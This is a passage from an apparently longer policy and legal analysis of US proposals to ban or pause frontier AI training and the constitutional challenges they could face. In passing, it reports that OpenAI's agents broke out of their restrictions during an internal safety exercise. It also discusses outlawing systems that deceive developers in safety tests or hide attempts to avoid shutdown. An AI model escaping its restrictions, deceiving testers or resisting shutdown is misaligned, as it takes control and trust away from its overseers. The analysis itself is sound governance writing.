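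Developers would find it harder to avoid meeting the "greatly accelerate" criterion. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People could reasonably disagree about whether a doubling is "great", but a developer who risks prison would want to know before starting.

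### Prison and dissolution

Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could be convicted even if it never meant to build a banned system.

The September summary compares the AI bill's 20-year penalty to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Twenty years is the maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. But the closest nuclear law, the Atomic Energy Act's ban on private atomic weapons, carries a minimum sentence of 25 years, so the AI bill is more lenient. It is also more lenient than ControlAI's British draft, which allows life imprisonment.

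According to the summary, companies would face "the corporate death penalty", meaning dissolution. This would be an unusual federal punishment, because American companies are normally incorporated under state law, very often Delaware's. The bill's federal charters may make it easier to carry out, since the department could revoke a charter it had issued. Losing a charter could end a company's AI business even if the company survived.

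### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous to manage. It also notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their restrictions in July.

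These promises support the pause better than the permanent ban. Each company said it would stop if its safeguards fell behind, which implies it could resume once they caught up. The pause works similarly, though the government would decide when to lift it. The ban on superintelligence would remain even if safeguards improved.

According to Cappelletti, employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Speaking for himself and not his employer, Scholz said the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

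People who want AI regulation disagree about the proposal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the industry, wants a federal AI agency and could accept a pause of several years. But he opposes a permanent ban that applies only in the United States, and thinks the proposal underestimates how hard it is to measure AI against human performance. He prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre that would replace the ban with a very demanding licence. Developers could build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. Marcus was responding to the summary of 3 September. The later text partly met his objection by adding charters for advanced AI, but it kept a permanent ban on superintelligence.

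The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The week of the launch, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, made a much smaller request, urging an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

President Trump is a bigger obstacle. The day before the bill came out, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call. He is therefore unlikely to sign a law against building it. The bill also directs the new department to work with the State Department on a worldwide ban, which the president would have to negotiate. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev.

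Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives want potential 2028 presidential candidates to treat the ban as a priority, and Sanders said candidates had to start talking about it now.

### Testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced S.2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Its compute threshold is higher than the Sanders bill's, and the consequences of crossing it are much milder. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not deploy a system unless they did.

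S.2938 would give the department 90 days to set up the programme. According to CongressDocket, the department could demand a developer's materials, including the model's code, training data and parameters. Some of the testing would be classified. The programme would also prepare options for government oversight of superintelligence, up to nationalisation, according to Congress.wiki. The bill leaves open whether the government should ban, manage or own superintelligence, and the programme would gather evidence first.

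A developer that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That minimum would be a heavy penalty for a small company but less of a deterrent to one willing to spend $1 billion or more on chips for a single run of 10^27 FLOP, although a court could impose more.

The ban on deployment also has a large gap, because it does not cover a developer's internal use of a model. The U.S. Senate's text defines deploying a system as releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", which includes publishing a model's parameters. A laboratory that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and used it only to automate its own research would not have deployed it. The laboratory would not need permission to train the model or use it internally, but it would still have to join the programme and hand over information on request, because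 the bill's definition of developing a system includes taking steps to start a training run.

Some of the harm that worries legislators can happen before release. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal safety exercise, when the deployment ban in S.2938 would not yet have applied. The Sanders bill expressly covers internal use.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has included a similar programme in a larger AI framework. According to her office's summary, this programme would also be part of the Department of Energy, and developers could not deploy their systems until they had met its requirements. Compulsory testing therefore has supporters in both parties, but no one has shown that a ban on training does.

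### Stopping construction instead of training

Six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders tried to restrict the data centers where companies train AI. His U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S.4214, dates from 25 March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, joined him in announcing it.

S.4214 would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That law would have to provide for federal safety reviews, protect workers and the environment, and give local communities a say, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would also restrict exports of AI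 hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to avoid the moratorium by building abroad.

S.4214 does not limit training, and companies could keep using the data centres they already had. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100 chips and gets 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or a little under ten months

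That developer could train a model larger than any known in late 2026 without any new construction. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take the same chips about eight years, so the moratorium would eventually limit the size of training runs, though only indirectly. Companies would also have to divide a fixed stock of chips between training new models and serving customers, although they could always prioritize training.

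A moratorium also has a wider potential coalition, because many of its supporters object mainly to what data centres do to local communities and the environment, rather than to dangerous capabilities. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, agree in opposing data centres. That coalition might not hold together in a vote on superintelligence, since a data centre that trained only harmless models would use just as much electricity.

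### A power to block

Two proposals from Anthropic would let the government stop a dangerous model without fixing a limit in advance. One is a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) says the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause that would override some state laws.

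Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a ceiling makes a large run illegal without requiring the government to show that the model would be dangerous. Under the draft, the model is legal until the government persuades a judge that a catastrophe is "imminent", a demanding standard for a technology whose abilities are hard to predict. The developer might finish the model long before officials could prove that a catastrophe was close.

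In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

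His proposed power to block applies to training, so officials could act before a dangerous model existed. How closely it resembled a ceiling would depend on the standard for using it. An agency could create a ceiling without a vote in Congress by blocking every training run above a certain size, but it might never block any if it had to prove a specific danger each time.

The waiting period would slow progress but would not limit how capable models could eventually become. If a company otherwise took six months between model generations, a wait of 60 to 90 days would make each cycle a third to a half longer. The company would still reach the same models after several years, unless officials blocked them.

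David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This is a common charge against rules that large companies propose for themselves, and Anthropic could indeed afford compulsory evaluators more easily than a small competitor could. The objection is weaker against a power to block the riskiest training, which would mostly affect Anthropic and its closest rivals.

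Other members of Congress have preferred standards and outside checks. *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, sets out the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would write the Commerce Department's AI standards centre into law and define a role for independent verification organisations. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the milder Stop Rogue AI Act on the day that Sanders and Casar announced their ban. It would have the standards agency NIST publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reports.

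### The states, Europe and Canada

No American state is known to have considered a ban on training above a fixed amount of compute. The laws in California and New York set only thresholds above which other requirements apply. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, according to Cappelletti. Neither measure is known to limit the size of a training run.

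New York's legislature came closest to forbidding a frontier model. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The clause set no compute ceiling, and it was dropped from the final law during negotiations with the governor.

In March 2024 the European Parliament approved the AI Act, under which extra duties begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the same figure that Sanders and Casar chose for their pause. The Act's outright bans cover practices such as social scoring and do not depend on training compute. No proposal to turn the 10^25 figure into a ceiling appears to have reached the Parliament.

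Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems and made it a crime to release one that was likely to cause serious harm, if the person responsible knew of the danger or was reckless about it. It did not limit training compute, and no later Canadian bill is known to do so.

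### How far the American proposals have got

The table applies each proposal to a developer that plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | The planned run | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, S.5493 | Superintelligence, precursor traits and, during the pause, work on advanced AI | Illegal during the pause; later legal with a charter if the model has no banned trait | Bill introduced |
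| Hawley and Blumenthal, S.2938 | Deployment by developers that refuse testing | Legal | Bill introduced |
| Sanders, S.4214 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Legal in an existing data centre | Bill introduced |
| Gottheimer and Lawler | Nothing; the guidelines are voluntary | Legal | Bill introduced |
| Anthropic's draft | Models that a court agrees to block | Legal unless a court intervenes | Text drafted |
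| Amodei's outline | Training that the government blocks | Legal unless the government intervenes | No statutory text |

None of the bills in the table is known to have had a committee vote. Sanders hosted an expert briefing for other senators the week before he introduced S.5493, but it was not a formal hearing on the bill. In the spring, Congress.wiki listed no progress on S.4214 since the day it was introduced.

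No legislature is known to have voted on a ban on training above a fixed number of operations. California's SB 1047, which passed both chambers in 2024, used a threshold only to trigger regulatory requirements.

All the bills now before Congress will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Casar may start with a smaller bill. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" restricting recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The restriction would last until people had better control of the situation, and he thought even Republicans might support it.

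When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to S.5493. But Reason found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The closest it comes to a definition is the clause on automating or greatly accelerating AI research. If Casar copied that clause into a shorter bill, he would have to decide how much help from AI is too much, and laboratories already rely heavily on such help.

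## Free speech objections under the US Constitution

Developers would almost certainly challenge an American ceiling on AI training under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and binds the states as well as Congress. Their argument would have four steps:

1. Computer code is speech.
2. Training a model is a way of writing code or gathering knowledge.
3. A ban on training therefore restricts speech.
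4. The restriction fails the level of review that courts must apply to it.

As of December 2026, no American legislature has enacted a training ceiling, so no court is known to have ruled on one. xAI would be an obvious first plaintiff, since it trained two of the three models known to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training, and it sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws between December 2025 and July 2026.

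### Code as speech

The first step goes further than the courts have. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a government licence. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him in *Bernstein* (1999) because cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The ruling covered source code, which people write and read, but expressly left out object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never happened. The opinion has no legal force, though other courts still cite it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

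In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another challenge to the encryption rules, the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted the program's function.

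Taken literally, the reasoning in *Junger* would protect almost anything, even a padlock. Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works.

The scripts that control a training run are written in ordinary programming languages, so these cases give a developer a good claim to publish them. A compute ceiling would let anyone write, publish and teach those scripts. It would only stop people from running them on enough chips for long enough to exceed the limit.

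### Training as writing or gathering knowledge

The second step is harder to assess because training produces weights (a model's parameters). *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are almost never anyone's expression, since no human writes them or can read them.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that a language model can be protected speech even though it is stored as numbers people can't read. The paper compares the model to a digital photograph, which is also an unreadable string of numbers until software decodes it. It also argues that people choose what a model learns from, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

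Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. A majority of the Supreme Court wrote that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, even when algorithms do the sorting. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts and offered that passage as guidance. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human has made an expressive choice if a language model decides which posts are hateful.

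Even if *Moody* covers the choice of training data, a ceiling doesn't interfere with that choice. A developer could train on Fox News, MSNBC or both, as long as the run stayed under the ceiling. The developer would have to argue that size is an editorial decision too, and could do so on the ground that a larger model can represent its sources in finer detail.

The claim about knowledge rests mainly on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for drug marketing when those records showed what each doctor prescribed. The Supreme Court struck the law down and described creating and sharing information as speech. A developer could argue that a model is information it has created from data. But Vermont had singled out one kind of speaker with one kind of message, and the Court did not decide whether raw data always counts as speech. The Court also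 repeated that laws aimed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally.

An older case, *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), is worse for developers. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel to Cuba, rejecting a citizen's claim that it stopped him from informing himself. It reasoned that the right to speak does not include an unlimited right to gather information. Several appeals courts have since protected people who film the police in public, so gathering information has some protection. Training resembles filming in that it makes a record, but no appeals court has yet drawn that comparison.

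xAI has tried to get a court to accept the second step. It told a federal court that developing a model is an "expressive act", as reported in JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The court did not decide the point. It suspended penalties after both sides asked it to put the case on hold, because the legislature might replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

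xAI challenged a California law requiring it to publish summaries of its training data. In March 2026, a judge refused to block the law, finding that the company had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed. A company challenging a ceiling would be wise to bring evidence of specific expression that the ceiling had prevented.

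### Are a model's answers speech?

If a model's answers are speech, developers can also support the third step by arguing that preventing the model from existing suppresses that speech.

Judges disagree about whether algorithmic output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's words as speech at that stage. The parties later settled. OpenAI is making a First Amendment defence in a pending case brought by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects social media companies' decisions to block posts but not their recommendations. Techdirt's *Federal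 Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises this distinction as badly reasoned. If other courts adopt it, *Moody* will be less useful to developers.

Scholars are just as divided. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) thinks Conway was wrong to look for a human choice behind each answer, since nobody doubts that Jackson Pollock's paintings are expression even though he didn't plan where every drop of paint would land. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld an American's right to receive communist propaganda by post without having to ask for it, and Barthold argues that people have the same right to read what a machine writes.

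Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users have no speech right to receive them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a middle position. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model as an amplified form of human speech, but not to give the model rights of its own.

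The middle position seems the most likely to prevail, since a pamphlet drafted by a chatbot is still protected speech. But it gives a developer little help against a compute ceiling, which leaves people free to use any lawful model for any message. Even Barthold accepts that a state may regulate an AI company's energy use and cybersecurity, and a compute ceiling looks more like a limit on electricity than a rule about what a model may say.

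### Conduct that only incidentally involves speech

Many laws restrict speech without being intended to. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The government wanted people to keep their cards so that it could run the draft, whatever they thought about the war. Such a law survives if it is within the government's power, furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restricts expression no more than that interest requires.

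In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York had closed an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure didn't require First Amendment review, since prostitution expresses nothing and the law applied to any premises. Salib and colleagues make a similar comparison with a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

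A government defending a ceiling would cite *Arcara* first. If training is only industrial activity, almost any reasonable limit on it is valid. But *Arcara* has an exception for laws that single out people engaged in expression, and the Supreme Court's example was *Minneapolis Star* (1983). Minnesota had taxed the paper and ink used by publications, exempting the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few of the largest newspapers paid. The Court struck the tax down even though it found no intent to censor.

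A ceiling at 10^26 FLOP would also apply to a few very large producers, and all three models known to exceed it are language models. The government could answer that its rule applies equally to weather forecasting and protein design, while Minnesota's covered only the press. That answer is fair, but it is less convincing because no one seems to be planning a weather model that large.

Because of this exception, a government should expect a court to at least assume that the First Amendment applies and go on to decide the level of review.

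### The two levels of review

Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. If a less restrictive rule would work about as well, the law usually fails.

Intermediate scrutiny, the level applied in *O'Brien*, applies to content-neutral laws. The government's interest need only be important, and the law need not be the least restrictive option as long as it doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government still has to produce evidence. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law creating buffer zones around abortion clinics because the state had not seriously tried less intrusive methods.

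A statute could limit compute by forbidding anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or limit capability by forbidding anyone to build a system that can persuade or deceive people much better than a human can. The Sanders and Casar bill, S.5493, contains both kinds of rule, with a pause at 10^25 FLOP and a ban on systems that deceive humans.

### A ban above 10^26 FLOP

In 2023, Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* considered a limit on model size. Supporters could say such a limit targets computation and affects artists only incidentally. Opponents could reply that producing text, images and music is a main use of these models, so the effect on expression is far from incidental.

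Paradis would apply strict scrutiny because he considers language models pure speech and thinks a limit on their size burdens the creation of speech. Even if he is right about the models, strict scrutiny does not follow. Music is speech too, yet the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to New York's control of concert volume in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) because the control did not depend on the songs' content. An inspector could likewise enforce a compute ceiling without reading the training data or the model's answers.

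Intermediate scrutiny is therefore more likely to apply. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing mass casualties plainly qualifies. It is harder to say whether the ceiling fits the danger. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed under 10^26 FLOP. The government could cite this as evidence that developers can still build excellent models, so the burden on expression is small, while a challenger could cite it to show that the limit doesn't stop dangerous models.

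The government would probably win if Congress had collected evidence that training runs above the limit carry extra danger and had explained why testing them wouldn't be enough. Without such a record, the government would have serious difficulty under *McCullen*.

The ceiling would probably fail strict scrutiny. A challenger would propose testing models above the threshold instead, a less restrictive alternative that several leading advocates of compute thresholds prefer. A state defending the ceiling would have to explain why it had rejected their advice.

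Mark and Scher worry that outright moratoriums could come close to "classic prior restraints", government orders that forbid speech before anyone has heard it. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. They consider an approval system safer if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if the government has to justify each refusal. Their concern seems stronger for a ban on a particular model than for a general ceiling, which neither singles out a message to forbid nor gives officials discretion to reject developers whose politics they dislike.

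### A ban on persuasive or deceptive systems

To enforce the second statute, an official would have to read what a system writes and measure whether people believed it. The statute would thus restrict systems for the effect their words have on listeners. The Supreme Court held in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992) that listeners' reactions are not a content-neutral reason for regulation, and it added in *Sorrell* that fear that speech might persuade people is not a lawful reason to silence it.

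The deception half of the statute has a similar problem. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to exclude false statements as a class from First Amendment protection. The government can punish lies told to obtain money, but the statute would also ban a system that bluffs at poker or writes a convincing unreliable narrator.

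A statute that limits an AI system's ability to persuade would also limit its ability to talk smokers into quitting or draft an effective campaign speech. A defender would say that the statute regulates a machine's ability and leaves every human free to persuade. If courts still applied strict scrutiny, the government would have trouble explaining why laws against fraud were not enough.

A limit on AI capability could be more vulnerable to a free speech challenge if it singled out particular viewpoints. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court found that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy discriminated by viewpoint and probably violated a talk therapist's rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Missouri Conversion Therapy Ban Case Poised to Be Sent Back* (2026). A ban on all persuasive systems would not discriminate by viewpoint, but testing only for persuasion towards extremism would bring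 it closer to the Colorado law.

Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools is the nearest real test. It prohibits developers and websites from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photo did not show. Lawmakers passed it in May 2026 by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The state says the law targets tools. Critics such as Techdirt accept that the images are harmful but call the law far too broad.

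Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and left the free speech question for later (Klasfeld, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, 2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). This temporary order stopped a law that passed almost unanimously and targets conduct few people defend. A ban on persuasion would cover much more valuable speech.

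Other capability bans would be easier to defend. A ban on systems that can break into computers concerns what the software does, as in *Corley*. Drafters could also limit the deception ban to systems that mislead their own developers in safety tests or conceal attempts to avoid shutdown. These resemble a car that cheats on an emissions test, and banning such systems would not deprive the public of any ideas.

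### National security

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the most useful recent precedent for a ceiling. Congress had made it illegal for American companies to distribute or host TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, found the law content-neutral, and unanimously upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. The justices deferred to the government's prediction that China could use the app to collect data on some 170 million Americans, and did not require proof that this had already happened. The government would want the same deference for its predictions about the danger from future AI models.

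However, the Court stressed that its decision was narrow. The threat came from a foreign adversary, and TikTok could stay in business by changing owners. An American developer has no foreign owner to replace and would have no way to make a large training run lawful under a strict ceiling.

*TikTok* gives less support to a ban on persuasive systems. The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw, but the Court relied on data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to welcome the Court's decision not to endorse the manipulation argument.

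A ban on systems that help people make biological weapons has better support, even though a judge might call it content-based. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two foreign terrorist groups, because any help could free resources for violence. As Mark and Scher point out, the government didn't have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. But the Court emphasised that people could still speak independently in the groups' favour.

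### Publishing research and weights

A ban on publishing AI research is much harder to defend than a ban on training, because a scientific paper is clearly speech. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher say that an order blocking publication requires proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. The phrase comes from a concurring opinion by Justice Potter Stewart that only one other justice joined, though later judges have treated it as a guide.

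In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin thought the government had met the standard and stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it. The judge knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but someone defending a secrecy order on a training method would have to show that publishing it would lead to a catastrophe, perhaps through a system that nobody had built.

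The First Amendment complicates the research restrictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher's employer, wants. The government usually could not suppress a paper describing a more efficient algorithm, even if the paper helped developers get round a compute limit. Forbidding the experiments behind the paper might be easier, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects experiments.

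The free speech claim is less certain for model weights than for papers. Rozenshtein sees no general right to distribute weights, because they mainly tell a machine what to do. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) adds, in a discussion of copyright, that weights reflect human authorship less clearly than object code, which comes from a program that someone wrote. If Paradis is right that weights encode speech, banning their release looks more like banning a book.

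Rozenshtein allows for two exceptions. A restriction on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model at all. The First Amendment would also apply to someone who released weights as a protest, although the government could still win under *O'Brien*.

The Biden administration avoided most of the free speech dispute in January 2025, when it placed export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. A ban on publishing weights could not include the same exemption. It would also have to prevent the first release, because no court order can recall the copies.

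## Property, vagueness, delegation and state power under the US Constitution

A ceiling that survives a free speech challenge could still face four other constitutional objections. Developers could argue that it takes their property without payment, that it is too vague to obey, or that it gives an agency power that belongs to Congress. If a state passed the ceiling, they could also argue that only the federal government may set one. No American court is known to have ruled on these objections to a limit on AI training. The nearest precedents are cases about the regulation of other goods, including eagle feathers, raisins, designer drugs and pork.

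### Property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally remedy a taking with money, so a successful claim would make a federal ceiling expensive for the government but leave it in force.

When a rule restricts what owners may do with their property, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it. The Supreme Court considered how much the refusal cost the owner, how far it upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action it was. The owner lost, partly because it could keep running the station as before.

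The owner of a data centre would be in a similar position. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, reaches 10^25 FLOP in about three days. Under a ceiling at that level, the cluster would have to stop training that model, but it could lawfully train about 125 others of the same size in a year, or serve customers instead. The data centre could therefore stay in use, although it could lose value if the owner had counted on renting it out for much larger runs.

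A takings claim based only on lost profits is weak. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even those that dealers already owned, because the dealers could still keep them, give them away or charge people to see them. A temporary ban is even easier to defend. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts would treat the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill the same way unless it lasted many years. The government would therefore probably owe no compensation for barring future training runs.

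Destroying an existing model is riskier. The Sanders and Casar bill would have a new agency supervise the destruction of superintelligence, and its ban on possessing systems with certain traits would also force owners to delete some less capable models.

A developer seeking compensation would first have to show that its model's weights are property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets, in that case Monsanto's test data on pesticides, qualify as property. Weights fit that description unless they have been published. Monsanto could seek compensation for data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the terms. OpenAI would likewise have a stronger claim for a model it trained before a ban than for one it trained under a charter that allowed the government to order deletion.

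*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) is the developer's strongest precedent. A federal programme to keep prices up had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Court called this a physical taking and rejected the argument that growers had accepted it by choosing to sell raisins. It distinguished *Monsanto* partly because raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. A developer could say that an order to erase a model removes everything the owner had, whereas the feather dealers kept their feathers. The government would answer that it gains nothing from the erasure, and that a frontier model is dangerous, as pesticides are.

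Older cases favour the government. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that spread a fungus to apple orchards, without compensating them for the trees. More recently, a federal rule made gun owners destroy or surrender bump stocks, which make a rifle fire faster. A federal appeals court denied them compensation in *McCutchen* (2021), reasoning that an existing ban on machine guns had always limited their ownership. No such ban covers AI models, so that reasoning would not help the government much against a company whose model was legal when it was built.

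The government could probably destroy a model without paying compensation if the developer had built it illegally or if officials could show it was about to cause a disaster. If the model was lawful and had harmed nobody, the government would face a serious claim for its market value. Renting the chips for a training run close to 10^27 FLOP costs around $1 billion, and a successful model may be worth far more. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention compensation. Congress could avoid most of the problem by letting companies keep existing models, as MIRI proposes, but those models would then stay in use.

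### Vagueness

A criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police, prosecutors and judges to decide that. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a law that imposed at least 15 years in prison on certain gun offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Those felonies included any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical case of the earlier crime and then decide how much risk was enough. The Court held that these two uncertainties together made the clause void. It also rejected the idea that a vague law is valid as long as it clearly covers some conduct.

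The "match or exceed" test that Sanders and Casar first published, which carried a 20-year sentence, would have had a similar vagueness problem. If a model outperformed the average adult at most tasks but did worse than the best specialists, one prosecutor could bring charges and another could decline, and both could defend their decision from the statute's words.

The later text, which requires a system to exceed humans in most domains or tasks, would leave them with much the same disagreement.

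The government would have two good replies. First, the *Johnson* opinion expressly left in place the many laws under which juries apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct, and a jury in a superintelligence case would have a real model and its test results to consider. Second, courts prefer to narrow a vague law when they can. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court saved a broad fraud statute by limiting it to bribes and kickbacks. A judge could similarly read the ban as covering only systems that outperform leading specialists at nearly everything, which would save the ban but exclude many of the models that worry its supporters.

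The ban on precursor traits is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because it covers anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. To apply it, a court would have to imagine how a technology might develop, which is close to the guesswork that led the Supreme Court to strike down the provision in *Johnson*.

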